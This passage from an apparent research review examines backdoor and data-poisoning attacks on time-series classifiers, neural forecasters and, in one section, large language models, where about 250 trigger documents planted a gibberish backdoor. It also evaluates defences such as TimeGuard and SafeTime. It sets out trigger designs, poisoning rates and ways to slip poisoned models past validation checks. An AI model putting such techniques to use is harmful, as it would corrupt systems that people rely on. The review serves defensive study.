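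The size of the training set may matter more. The racket-sports data had only 242 training recordings, and the noise segment worked on 90.9% of them but only 71.5% of new ones, which suggests that the networks partly memorised the poisoned examples instead of learning the trigger. With 8,926 recordings of household devices, the same kind of trigger succeeded more than 97% of the time on four of the five classifiers, but only 39% on the fifth. This is a single dataset, however, and its recordings are short, so the 15 noisy readings took up more of each one, which could also explain the higher success rate.

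Some defences designed for images were also less effective against generated triggers. Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that pushes any input into one class. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it removed most or all of the effect of image-style triggers but lowered the generator's success rate by only a few percentage points, because the generator makes a new trigger for each recording. Attacks on images can also use a different trigger for each input.

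### What the frequency analysis explains

Any recording can be written as a sum of waves, from slow swings to rapid jitter. Huang and colleagues measured how sensitive a classifier is to each of these frequencies. They added a small wave *u<sub>k</sub>* of frequency *k* to every recording and calculated the average increase in the classifier's loss:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \ell\big(f(x_i + \lambda u_k),\, y_i\big) - \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big]$$

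Here *f* is the classifier, *x<sub>i</sub>* is a recording with label *y<sub>i</sub>*, *N* is the number of recordings, and λ sets the size of the wave. A large *S<sub>k</sub>* means the classifier relies heavily on that frequency.

Recurrent networks, which read a series step by step and carry a memory forward, were more sensitive to low-frequency waves, while convolutional networks, which look for short local patterns, were more sensitive to medium and high frequencies. The earlier triggers that Huang and colleagues examined on a recurrent network were strongest at medium or high frequencies, where that network was less sensitive. They call this mismatch the root cause of the poor results.

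FreqBack therefore looks for a small trigger that moves a recording into the chosen class and is strongest at the frequencies where *S<sub>k</sub>* is large. Its average success rate was above 90% on all eight datasets, and average clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. The attacker controls the training process and uses 50% backdoor data, which are close to ideal conditions for an attack.

However, the last column of the table suggests that matching the frequencies contributes little. On the seven datasets with complete figures, average success was 82.9% for PGD, 94.7% for FreqBack without frequency matching, and 95.3% with it. Almost all of the improvement over PGD must come from other parts of the method, such as how it optimises the trigger. The frequency measurements describe real differences between networks, but they don't establish why the older triggers failed.

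The high success rates are also hard to interpret because FreqBack computes a new trigger for each test recording by optimising it against the finished model. An inference-time attack works the same way, so these triggers might fool a classifier with no backdoor. Running the same optimisation on a clean model would show how much the poisoning adds. The version that *TimeGuard* adapts for forecasters learns one trigger to use everywhere, which reduces this ambiguity.

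The frequency approach came from image research. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that many image triggers leave strong traces at high frequencies, and used these traces to detect triggers 98.5% of the time. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes an attack that selects which frequencies of an image to alter according to the model's sensitivity.

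### Poisoned bank transactions

Some sequences consist of events instead of measurements. A bank may store a customer's history as a list of merchant category codes, which record the type of business that received each payment, such as a grocer or an airline. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers that use such lists to predict whether a customer will leave, which of two age groups they belong to, and whether they are married.

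The attack adds whole events to a sequence, because event codes are names and can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the basic version, the attacker appends one or two rare codes to 10% of the training sequences and flips those sequences' labels. The same codes at the end of a new sequence then act as the trigger. A customer might be able to supply the trigger by making a real purchase, without breaking into the bank's records at that stage.

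Rare codes made the strongest triggers. One or two were enough if each accounted for at most 0.1% of all events, while common codes required four or five. This is probably because few clean training examples contradict what the model learns about a rare code. Rarity also helps the defender, who can look for rare codes that nearly always come with the same label.

The study assumes that a bank compares any new model with the one in use and rejects the new one if too many predictions have changed. Ermilova and colleagues tried three ways to pass this test, all of which require the attacker to control training as well as the data. The simplest penalizes the new model during training for departing from the clean model's predictions, but this helped only moderately.

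Another method starts with the clean model and changes only the numbers that represent two rare codes. This left accuracy on clean data unchanged to three decimal places. The backdoor worked well for marital status, where the model gave the attacker's answer for 82% to 86% of sequences with the trigger, compared with 41% to 76% on the other two tasks. The clean models were right only 55% to 64% of the time, so they would give the attacker's answer for roughly 36% to 45% of sequences even if the trigger had no effect. The weakest of these backdoors therefore did almost nothing.

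The third method builds a model with three output stages. A detector checks for the trigger, then passes the sequence to either an honest output or a poisoned one. The detector was right at least about 99% of the time, and the poisoned output gave the attacker's answer for 95% to almost 100% of triggered sequences. However, anyone who inspected the model's design could see the extra parts. The table shows how often two kinds of poisoned model made the same prediction as the clean model on ordinary data.

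| | Customer leaving | Age group | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences in the dataset | 3,890 | 29,862 | 721,580 |
| Agreement, ordinary poisoned model | 62.3% | 75.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement, three-output model | 81.0% | 71.0% | 88.8% |

The three-output design made a clear difference only in predicting which customers would leave, and it lowered agreement on age prediction. The figures also show that a poisoned model can be about as accurate as the old one yet give different predictions for more than a third of customers, so a bank should compare individual predictions as well as accuracy. Two models trained on clean data would also differ on some customers, especially on a task this hard, so the bank needs to know that normal rate before treating disagreement as evidence of tampering.

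### A fixed number of poisoned documents

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its targets come from the sequence itself, as a forecaster's do, but its training text is mostly separate documents, so a false sentence in one does not become an input or target in another. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents, scattered at random, were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was about the same. In a related experiment,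 further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

If the same holds for time-series classifiers, the percentages in these studies could be misleading. A 10% rate is at most 389 sequences in the dataset on customers leaving, but about 72,000 in the one on marital status, where the hidden backdoor worked much better. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. A proper test would vary the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately, as Souly and colleagues did. It is less clear what to count for a forecasting model, because one long history is in effect a single document.

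### Order in time or data format

Much of the difference between these classifiers and forecasters comes from how people arrange the data. The attacker can choose labels freely because they are in a separate column, and each false reading affects one example because the recordings don't overlap. If an engineer cut overlapping windows from one long smartwatch recording and labelled each window, a false reading would enter several examples, as it does in forecasting, although the task would still be classification. The small training sets come from the public collections that researchers use, and the limits on altering event codes would also apply to an unordered list of purchases.

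The frequency results depend on the arrangement of readings, because neighbouring readings form a curve, much as neighbouring pixels form a surface in an image. They do not depend on the direction of time, since reversing every recording would leave the strength of each frequency unchanged.

In one of the transaction experiments, a backdoor in one type of recurrent network worked on the age data only when the trigger came at the very end of the sequence. Those sequences have between 700 and 900 events. On the customer churn data, with at most 200 events per sequence, the backdoor worked with the trigger in every position tested. The network reads events from oldest to newest, so an early signal may fade before the network reaches the end. A trigger at the end suits an attacker who can add new transactions but not rewrite old ones.

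Time also limits an attacker who has to insert the trigger during a recording, because the trigger can depend only on the data recorded so far. Gong and colleagues studied this causal constraint. The attacks by Jiang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues compute each trigger from the complete recording, which is possible with a stored heartbeat but not with a gesture in progress. Their success rates may therefore not carry over to attacks made during a recording.

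## Experiments on neural forecasting models

The backdoor experiments are designed to make a neural forecaster produce a particular false forecast, whereas most experiments that alter a forecaster's live inputs are designed only to make its forecasts less accurate.

### Altered inputs to trained forecasters

The first attacks on neural forecasters borrowed methods from image research. The attacker calculates how the error responds to each past value, then nudges every value in the direction that increases the error. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2023), Linbo Liu, Youngsuk Park and colleagues described a variant specific to multivariate data, in which sparse changes to a few series can shift the forecast for a different one. Someone who checks only that series' history may find nothing wrong.

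In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked forecasters built on language models. Their attacker can query the forecaster but doesn't know its parameters. The attacker doesn't know the true future either, so the attack tries to push the forecast toward random noise with the same mean and spread as the input. To choose which way to shift the 96 past values, the attacker adds a small random pattern to them and checks how the 48-step forecast moves relative to that noise. The attack then shifts every past value up or down by 2% of the dataset's mean.

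With the printed formula, the attacker tests only one random pattern of ups and downs and learns only whether to use it as is or swap the ups and downs. The attack should therefore do somewhat more harm than random noise of the same size, but less than an attack based on the model's parameters.

The results fit that expectation. The table shows the average percentage rise in mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the forecast errors, across four of the five datasets. It omits Istanbul traffic, where several printed figures are impossible because the MAE exceeds the square root of the mean squared error.

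| Forecaster | Training on the test datasets | Rise with random noise | Rise with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | None | 11% | 24% |
| LLaMa 2 | None | 6% | 14% |
| Mistral | None | 8% | 10% |
| TimeGPT | None | 4% | 31% |
| Time-LLM | 10% of the data | 3% | 34% |
| iTransformer | Full training set | 7% | 12% |
| TimesNet | Full training set | 1% | 5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that language-model forecasters are generally less robust than conventional ones (the last two rows). But the two conventional models also had far more training on the test data, and Mistral did slightly better than iTransformer. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of the size limit also depends on the data. Exchange rates seldom move by 2% in a day, and even random noise of that size raised every forecaster's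 error on the exchange-rate data.

Attacks like these usually change the input to each forecast separately, but consecutive forecasts share readings. With 96 steps of history, the same reading is an input to 96 consecutive forecasts. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) points out that under earlier attacks, a noon reading might therefore have to be 58 in one forecast and 63 in the next. An intruder who controls the forecaster's input at every run could supply both values, but someone falsifying a meter could not, because a stored reading has only one value.

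Su and colleagues allowed one change per reading, of at most 10% of its value, and chose it using all the forecasts that depend on that reading. On hourly data from electricity transformers, this raised the mean squared error by 10.9%, averaged over four forecasters. Eight earlier attacks raised it by 0.8% to 6.4% under the same rule. Those attacks could change the same reading differently for different forecasts, so Su and colleagues picked one of the changes at random, which probably weakened the attacks. Their own attack can use the actual values of the next 191 hourly readings, almost eight days of data, to choose a change to one reading, so the result overstates what a live attacker could do.

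Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attack a live data stream. They trained a convolutional network to forecast household electricity use one step ahead from minute-by-minute readings. On data from 25 houses in Austin, Texas, their attack changed readings by up to 5% of the data's range and produced a root mean squared error of 0.241 at the attacked moments. A rival attack that altered a similar share of moments, without selecting them, produced an error of 0.100. The reported 2.42-fold increase in error comes from this comparison.

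The ratio therefore compares two attacks, and the paper doesn't give the network's error on clean inputs. The selection rule picks moments with wide prediction intervals, many of them at peaks in demand, when the network would probably forecast badly anyway. Errors might therefore be higher at those moments than at random ones even if the attacker changed nothing. The advantage also varied with the size of the changes, shrinking to 8% in one test on a single household with changes three times as large. To isolate the benefit of good timing, an experimenter would have to compare clean and attacked errors at the same moments.

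The harm also varies greatly between series. Anand and Pappas attacked the Spacetime forecaster on three benchmark datasets while keeping the false inputs below a detector's alarm threshold. The MAE rose nearly sixfold on San Francisco traffic, by 14% on river flow and by only 0.3% on US births. The threshold was about twice as high for the traffic data, which may explain part of the difference.

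### How BackTime plants a false future

In BackTime, the backdoor attack by Lin and colleagues, the trigger and the target pattern that follows it both start from the last true reading before the trigger. The four-step trigger may differ from that reading by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and the seven-step target pattern by at most 0.4.

Suppose the factory's meter reads 60 at noon and its readings have a standard deviation of 20. The trigger then keeps the readings from 13:00 to 16:00 between 56 and 64. A cone-shaped target pattern rises to at most 68 and returns to 60 by 23:00. A model trained on many such events should learn to forecast this bump after a trigger, whatever the level of demand. The limits make the false readings harder to notice, but they prevent the attacker from producing a wildly wrong forecast.

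Like other poisoning attacks, BackTime is a two-level optimisation. It looks for the trigger that brings the trained model's forecasts closest to the target pattern:

$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\beta(t)\,\ell_A\big(f(h_t;\theta^*),\,y_t\big)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell_B\big(f(h_t;\theta),\,y_t\big)\big]$$

Here *g* is the trigger, *f* is the forecaster, and *h<sub>t</sub>* and *y<sub>t</sub>* are the history and future in one window of the poisoned series.

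The weight β(*t*) measures how fully a window is poisoned. If the history contains the whole trigger, the weight is the share of the target pattern that falls in the forecast period. Otherwise, it is zero. A forecast that starts right after the trigger has a weight of 1, and one that starts three steps later has a weight of 4/7 because four of the seven pattern steps remain. The weights from one event add up to 4, so each event counts as much as four complete examples.

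Lin and colleagues find an approximate solution by alternately training two networks. One is a surrogate for the victim's forecaster, and the other generates a trigger from the readings that immediately precede the trigger. Each time the surrogate learns from the current poisoned series, the generator adjusts its triggers to pull the surrogate's forecasts closer to the pattern. The generator also learns which of the attacked channels behave alike, because a trigger that works on one road sensor may work on similar ones.

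### Which moments are easiest to poison

To choose when to attack, Lin and colleagues ran a separate test on PEMS03, a set of traffic counts from 358 sensors on California highways. They trained a clean forecaster, sorted the timestamps by its error, and divided them into ten groups. For each group, they planted the same fixed trigger and pattern at every timestamp in the group and trained a new model. They compared how far the new and clean models' forecasts were from the poisoned future on the same data.

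Poisoning moved forecasts furthest towards the planted pattern at the timestamps that the clean model had forecast worst, so BackTime poisons the 3% of timestamps with the largest errors. Perhaps a model learns little about these timestamps from clean data, which makes its forecasts there easier to change. But the test may also be biased towards these timestamps, because the clean model's forecasts there may start further from the planted pattern and so have further to move.

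Moments that are hard to forecast can share other features, such as the time of day. When Obioma and colleagues used BackTime to poison electricity data for one forecaster, 85% of the events fell within the same four-hour period of the day. A model trained on that series could learn to associate the pattern with both the trigger and the usual shape of demand at that time of day.

### BackTime's results on five datasets

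The main tests used three traffic datasets (PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08), 21 weather variables, and seven measurements from an electricity transformer. Three forecasters, TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer, each predicted 12 steps from the previous 12. FEDformer was also the surrogate, so the results on the other two showed whether the triggers transfer to a different architecture.

Lin and colleagues compared BackTime with three simpler triggers. The first was a random signal, repeated unchanged at random times. The second was generated by a model trained to work backwards from the target pattern to a history that might precede it. The third copied the readings that came before the stretch of real data most similar to the target pattern. The second and third triggers could exceed BackTime's size limit.

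The table shows the MAE averaged over the three forecasters. Ordinary error is the distance between forecasts and the true values on clean inputs. Pattern error is the distance between forecasts and the target pattern on triggered inputs, except in the clean-training column, where the inputs have no trigger.

| Dataset | Ordinary error, clean training | Ordinary error, BackTime | Pattern error, clean training | Pattern error, best simple trigger | Pattern error, BackTime |
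|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.07 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 24.47 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| Transformer | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.53 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, triggered forecasts missed the target pattern by about as much as ordinary forecasts missed the true values. On the weather data, they missed it by almost twice as much.

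The fall from 35.62 to 17.52 on PEMS03 overstates the effect of the poisoning. A trigger holds the last four readings close to the value where the target pattern begins, so even a clean model might forecast something closer to the pattern when given a trigger. The main results do not include a clean model tested on triggered inputs.

The simpler triggers also did better than the averages suggest. BackTime had the lowest pattern error in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and forecaster. With FEDformer, however, the repeated random signal had an error of 15.70 on PEMS03, close to BackTime's 14.05, and 16.67 on PEMS04, well below BackTime's 25.92. With TimesNet on PEMS03, the random signal had no visible effect, while BackTime reduced the error to 20.83. Pairing any fixed signal with the same future many times may be enough for some forecasters, while others seem to need a trigger designed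 for the purpose.

The ordinary errors are too noisy to show small side effects of poisoning. On the weather data, the error fell by a third after poisoning, and FEDformer's error on PEMS04 fell from 28.83 to 21.51. Poisoning is unlikely to improve forecasts that much, so the models may have trained poorly on the clean data. The weather series also contains codes for missing values, as Obioma and colleagues note, which could distort its averages.

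Lin and colleagues also varied the amount of poison on PEMS03. The attack still worked with half as many poisoned timestamps. Adding channels strengthened the attack at first, then weakened it, possibly because the generator had more relationships to learn.

### A delay between trigger and effect

In BackTime, the target pattern always follows the trigger immediately and appears in all attacked channels at once. *Beyond Immediate Activation* removes both restrictions with an attack called TDBA. Each channel has its own delay, and the trigger encodes where in the forecast the pattern should appear.

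In the paper's motivating example, an attacker wants false rush-hour congestion forecasts for side roads after 30 minutes, for the main highway after an hour, and for roads around metro stations after two and a half hours. The experiments allow only shorter delays. The traffic forecasts cover 12 five-minute steps and the pattern takes up seven of them, so it can start at most 25 minutes late.

The study separates errors at the positions where the pattern should appear from errors elsewhere in the forecast. The table gives the first kind, averaged over three forecasters. One version of TDBA uses a trigger generator adapted from BackTime, and the other uses a forecaster that runs backwards from the false future.

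| Dataset | Best simple trigger | BackTime | TDBA, adapted generator | TDBA, backward forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 7.39 | 23.22 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| PEMS03 | 18.61 | 22.04 | 17.21 | 19.72 |
| PEMS04 | 32.04 | 30.75 | 27.85 | 27.40 |
| PEMS08 | 27.33 | 25.10 | 17.52 | 17.79 |
| Transformer (hourly) | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 2.22 |

The comparison puts BackTime at a disadvantage. Each BackTime model learned a single delay for every channel and was then tested on data in which delays varied randomly between channels. Its triggers could not indicate the right position. The result shows that BackTime cannot perform the new task, but it does not show that TDBA would beat BackTime at the original one.

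Removing the position information from TDBA itself gives better evidence for the idea. On PEMS03 with Autoformer, this raised the error at the attacked positions by 81% in one version and 94% in the other. The effect on ordinary accuracy is harder to judge, because the main results include no model trained on clean data.

### Forecasts of up to 720 steps

BackTime and TDBA both target forecasts of 12 steps. *BadTime* extends the horizon to as many as 720 steps. In forecasts that long, a short trigger at the end of the history tends to have little influence on distant steps. The attack puts pieces of the trigger in the channels that most influence the target channel. It places each piece at the delay where its channel is most strongly related to the target, because one channel may affect another after a delay. Temperature, for example, may affect electricity demand several hours later.

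The attack also mixes training windows whose true future resembles the target pattern with windows whose true future is very different. If all the poisoned windows were alike, the model could link the pattern to their common features instead of the trigger. In tests on hourly transformer data, an even mixture gave a pattern error of 0.300, compared with 0.372 for similar windows only, 0.333 for dissimilar ones only, and 0.408 for random selection.

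The next table shows the pattern error for TimesNet on the same data at four horizons. The pattern fills the first 55% of the forecast, or 396 steps at the longest horizon, but the error covers the whole forecast for the target channel.

| Horizon | Clean training | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
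| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

Across seven datasets and six forecasters at a horizon of 96, BackTime averaged 0.673 and BadTime averaged 0.288, which is 57% lower. Clean models averaged about 0.725, so BackTime barely worked at this horizon.

The attacker in BadTime runs the victim's training, while the attacker in BackTime can only alter the data. Control over training matters most when few windows are poisoned. In ordinary training, if 1% of the windows contain poison, they have about 1% of the influence on the model. BadTime averages the errors on clean and poisoned windows separately and combines the two averages with weights that the attacker chooses. The backdoor therefore has the same weight in the total whether the attacker poisons 1% of the windows or 10%. BadTime's result for 1% comes from a sensitivity test that varied only the poisoning rate, so it does not show that someone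 who can only falsify 1% of a dataset could achieve the same result.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that much of BadTime's advantage over BackTime comes from this control. When the standard training objective replaced the customised one, BadTime's pattern error on the transformer data rose from 0.312 to 0.561, compared with 0.750 for BackTime, so more than half of the advantage disappeared. The weaker version could still alter chosen windows without changing their neighbours and update the trigger during training, so an attack that used only the data might perform even worse.

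Other settings also favoured BadTime. Each main test had only one target channel, so BackTime's trigger generator had no relationships between channels to learn. *BadTime* adjusted two of its attack's weights for every combination of dataset and forecaster. It also describes BackTime as poisoning windows whose forecasts already resemble the pattern, but Lin and colleagues designed BackTime to poison the moments with the worst forecasts. The version tested may therefore differ from the original. A fair comparison would give both attackers the same access and tune both attacks equally.

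### Measuring whether a backdoor worked

Unlike a classifier's output, a forecast can move closer to the attacker's target by any amount, and the pattern error has no threshold for when it is close enough to count as a successful attack. The error also depends on the data, because an accurate forecast from a clean model will have a low pattern error if the attacker's pattern happens to lie near the true future.

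Obioma and colleagues count an attack as successful in a channel if the triggered forecast is closer to the attacker's target than to the true continuation. They subtract the success rate without the trigger from the rate with it to estimate how much the trigger adds.

BackTime, TDBA and two newer attacks, DEBA-MTS and IFBA, were re-run with the same 12-step history and horizon. DEBA-MTS uses a fixed trigger, while IFBA generates triggers to suit the context. The table shows results for DEBA-MTS and IFBA on FEDformer.

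| Attack and dataset | Success with trigger | Success without trigger | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBA-MTS, PEMS03 | 92.5% | 13.0% | 79.5 |
| DEBA-MTS, PEMS04 | 86.6% | 26.6% | 60.0 |
| DEBA-MTS, Weather | 100.0% | 1.1% | 98.9 |
| IFBA, PEMS03 | 91.5% | 27.6% | 63.9 |
| IFBA, PEMS04 | 87.6% | 29.9% | 57.7 |
| IFBA, Weather | 99.9% | 3.8% | 96.1 |

On the traffic data, between an eighth and a third of forecasts counted as successful attacks even without a trigger, so a raw success rate of about 90% overstates the attack's effect. BackTime's success rate was still an average of 64 percentage points higher with the trigger than without it, which is clear evidence that the backdoor works.

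The success rate does not show how close the forecast comes to the target. If the true values would average 60 and the target averages 68, a steady forecast of 65 counts as a full success and one of 63 as a failure. A planner who needs accuracy to within two units would regard both as wrong. The success rate is more informative when reported with the pattern error.

### Repeated benchmarks and live triggers

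These studies draw on a small pool of public data. The tests of BackTime and TDBA and the re-runs by Obioma and colleagues all use PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08, which come from one monitoring system on California highways. Success on all three is therefore closer to one repeated result than to three independent ones. Traffic and electricity use also follow strong daily cycles, so the results may not hold for series with less regular patterns.

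In the experiments, researchers write the triggers directly into the test inputs. With BackTime's settings on PEMS03, a real attacker would have to falsify about 107 of the 358 sensors for 20 minutes. BadTime needs only two channels but alters 14 readings in each, which covers 14 hours in the hourly transformer data.

Someone with that much live access could also attack a clean model directly by altering its inputs. Results for the two kinds of attack are hard to compare, because most tests of altered inputs measure how far forecasts move from the truth, while backdoor tests measure how close they come to a chosen pattern. None of the papers that introduced BackTime, TDBA and BadTime reports a test in which inputs to a clean model are changed by the same amount at inference time to produce the same pattern, so their results cannot show how much the attacker gains by also poisoning the training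 data.

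## Experiments with defences for forecasting models

Many defences against backdoors exist for image classifiers. Some remove suspicious examples before training, some change the training, some repair the finished model, and others screen live inputs. *TimeGuard* tested thirteen of these defences, covering all four kinds, on poisoned forecasters. This test is the most direct evidence on whether findings about static classifiers also apply to forecasters.

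### Thirteen defences built for classifiers

Each defence was adapted to forecasting with as few changes as possible. Forecasting data has no class labels, so defences that group training examples by label clustered similar examples instead. Defences that measure accuracy used forecast error. Most of the defences were run with several settings, so careless tuning probably does not explain the results.

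The table shows how six of the thirteen defences, plus TimeGuard, performed against the BackTime attack on the PEMS03 traffic data, averaged over three forecasters. A defender wants a low ordinary error and a high pattern error, which means that triggered forecasts are far from the attacker's target.

| Defence | Method | Needs clean data | Ordinary error | Pattern error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17.6 | 14.2 |
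| Spectral | Removes outlying examples | No | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| ABL | Unlearns examples that the model fits unusually fast | No | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| IMS | Searches for the trigger and prunes the model | Yes | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean data | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes inactive units, then trains further | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
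| TimeGuard | Trains on the most reliable parts of each window | No | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Only the methods with access to clean data helped much, and PDB also had the unrealistic advantage of knowing the trigger's length. Three detectors for live inputs had AUC scores between 0.48 and 0.50 on the same data, which is no better than guessing. The slowest took 278 seconds on 200 inputs that the forecaster alone processed in 2.5 seconds.

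*TimeGuard* attributes the failures to two causes. One is dilution, because BackTime poisons about 107 of the 358 sensors while most of these defences score a whole window at once. If an attacked sensor scores 2 on some measure of suspicion and a clean one scores 1, the window's average is only 1.3, a rise that ordinary variation can hide. Discarding the window would also throw away the data from about 251 clean sensors.

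The other cause is that poisoned windows soon become hard to distinguish by their training loss. ABL relies on image classifiers learning a backdoor faster than the real task, which gives poisoned images an unusually low loss early in training. When a forecaster was trained on poisoned weather data, its loss on poisoned windows matched its loss on clean ones within a few epochs (passes through the data). *TimeGuard* suggests two reasons, continuous outputs and overlapping windows, but does not test them separately.

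Dilution would be a difficulty for any model with many outputs and has little to do with time. A classifier gives one answer per image, while a 12-step forecast for 358 sensors contains 4,296 numbers, and an attacker can corrupt some of them and leave the rest unchanged.

### Deciding channel by channel

TimeGuard selects training data separately for each channel of each window, so when one sensor in a window is poisoned, the model can still train on the other 357.

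TimeGuard begins training with a small pool of windows that pass two tests. For the first, a second network learns to reconstruct the history from the future, and TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows that this network reconstructs best. Poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct because a trigger predicts the target pattern, but the pattern need not predict the trigger. The second test compares each window with its nearest neighbours, giving most weight to the steps where history meets future. It keeps the 20% that resemble their neighbours least, because poisoned windows tend to be near-copies of each other.

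After ten epochs, TimeGuard gradually enlarges the pool to half of each channel's windows by adding the lowest-loss windows from among the more distinctive ones.

A theorem in the paper explains why near-copies are hard for an attacker to avoid. It concerns a simplified forecaster that averages the outcomes of similar past histories. The forecaster's prediction is guaranteed to come close to the attacker's target only if the poisoned histories lie close to the triggered input, where they outweigh the clean ones.

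The benefit varied between datasets. On the weather data, the pattern error under BackTime rose from 15.9 to 66.5 with almost no change in ordinary error. On the electricity-transformer data, it rose only from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as with PDB, and the ordinary error increased by 14%.

Removing TimeGuard's channel-by-channel decisions lowered the pattern error on PEMS03 to 14.9, almost the undefended level, which supports the explanation based on dilution. The error fell to 22.9 when TimeGuard enlarged the pool by loss alone. Removing both starting tests left it almost unchanged at 38.6.

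A triggered forecast can have a high pattern error and still be wrong. Against a fixed random trigger, TimeGuard's pattern error was 104.7. In Lin and colleagues' tests on the same traffic data, a clean model's ordinary forecasts were about 36 from the pattern. The random trigger therefore probably disrupted the forecasts, though not in the direction the attacker wanted.

*TimeGuard* also tested an attacker who knew the defence and penalised similarity between poisoned windows. This reduced the pattern error with TimeGuard from 39.3 to 30.6, so the defence was weaker but still worked. The paper acknowledges that the case is harder when the trigger and target imitate a common natural shape, such as a steady rise, because removing those windows would also remove ordinary data.

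### What a backdoor must leave in the data

Obioma and colleagues look for evidence in the targets instead of the trigger. Their defence, SafeTime, rests on a proposition about models trained on squared error. Let *X* be a history that ends with a trigger, *m*(*X*) the average of what would naturally follow it, and *d*(*X*) the attacker's average change to what follows. The best possible forecaster, *f*\*, then predicts

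$$f^*(X) = m(X) + d(X)$$

The proof relies on the fact that squared error is smallest when the forecast equals the average of what follows. After a trigger, that average is the natural average plus the attacker's average change. If the average change is zero, the poisoned targets do not move the forecast, so there is no backdoor.

Suppose an attacker poisons a factory's meter readings on four days, and the histories before the four events are otherwise alike. These are the values one step after the trigger:

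| Event | Natural value | Recorded value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 67 | +9 |
| 2 | 62 | 68 | +6 |
| 3 | 60 | 71 | +11 |
| 4 | 64 | 70 | +6 |
| Average | 61 | 69 | +8 |

A model that fits the average of these events forecasts 69 after the trigger instead of 61. The attacker can vary the individual changes, but the model learns only the shared +8. If two of the events had raised the value by 8 and the other two had lowered it by 8, the model would have learned nothing from them.

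Repeating the event lets the model learn the response more precisely. The four changes have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so their average is uncertain by about 1.2. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so with 100 events of the same kind it falls to about 0.24. The defender then also has 100 examples of the same distortion to find. The defender's task is harder, though, because the received data do not include the natural values or mark which days the attacker chose.

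An attacker can plant a backdoor with changes that cancel overall by raising the target when demand was rising before the trigger and lowering it when demand was falling. The model's input history shows the direction, so the average change given that history is not zero. The proposition accounts for this, but a defender who averaged the changes across all events would miss the backdoor.

Most of the models that Obioma and colleagues tested used a different loss, which treats large errors more like absolute errors, so the proposition is useful as a guide to those models but isn't proven for them. The team also retrained one forecaster with squared error and with absolute error, and SafeTime defended against BackTime about equally well in both cases.

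### How SafeTime finds and replaces the targets

SafeTime first looks for changes that are unusual for the time of day. Traffic rises sharply every morning, so a small change at 03:00 may be more suspicious than a larger one at 08:00. SafeTime searches single channels and groups of channels, including unrelated channels whose values become extreme at the same moments.

It then checks whether the shapes around these moments repeat more than they should. For each channel *c*, it computes a contrast:

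$$\Gamma_c = A_c(\mathcal{B}) - \mathbb{E}\big[A_c(\text{same times of day, other days})\big]$$

*B* is the set of suspicious moments, and *A<sub>c</sub>* is the average match between the channel's shape at those moments and a template. To estimate the second term, SafeTime moves each moment by a random whole number of days and repeats this 200 times. The morning rise cancels because it matches the template equally well on other days, but a planted bump remains because it matches only where the attacker put it.

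A channel could look suspicious merely because it contributed to the template. SafeTime therefore tests each channel in a group against a template built from the others in the group, and compares its score with those of other channels. It then predicts the suspicious channel from channels not under suspicion and tests whether the pattern remains in the prediction errors. This second step removes some false alarms and finds a few attacked channels that the earlier tests missed.

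For each flagged channel, SafeTime replaces all the training targets with estimates from the unflagged channels at the same time steps. In the factory example, the estimate from the other meters for the value after the first trigger might be about 58, so the target changes from 67 to 58. SafeTime leaves the histories unchanged, including the triggers, and any forecaster can then train on the result.

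An attacker who changes a value in the series changes it both as a target and as a later input. SafeTime makes its repair after the series has been cut into windows, so it can correct a value as a target without changing it as an input. The trigger remains in the training data but now comes before ordinary values.

### Results on five datasets

The tests covered three traffic datasets plus weather and electricity data, using six forecasting architectures and four published attacks. SafeTime flagged 2,759 of the 2,765 channels attacked by BackTime and TDBA, or 99.8%. The next table gives the attack success rate with the trigger present, averaged over the datasets and architectures, and the change in ordinary error.

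| Defence | Success, BackTime | Ordinary error | Success, TDBA | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | | 54.0% | |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | −8.0% | 32.0% | −3.9% |
| TimeGuard | 31.1% | +3.9% | 55.1% | +6.2% |
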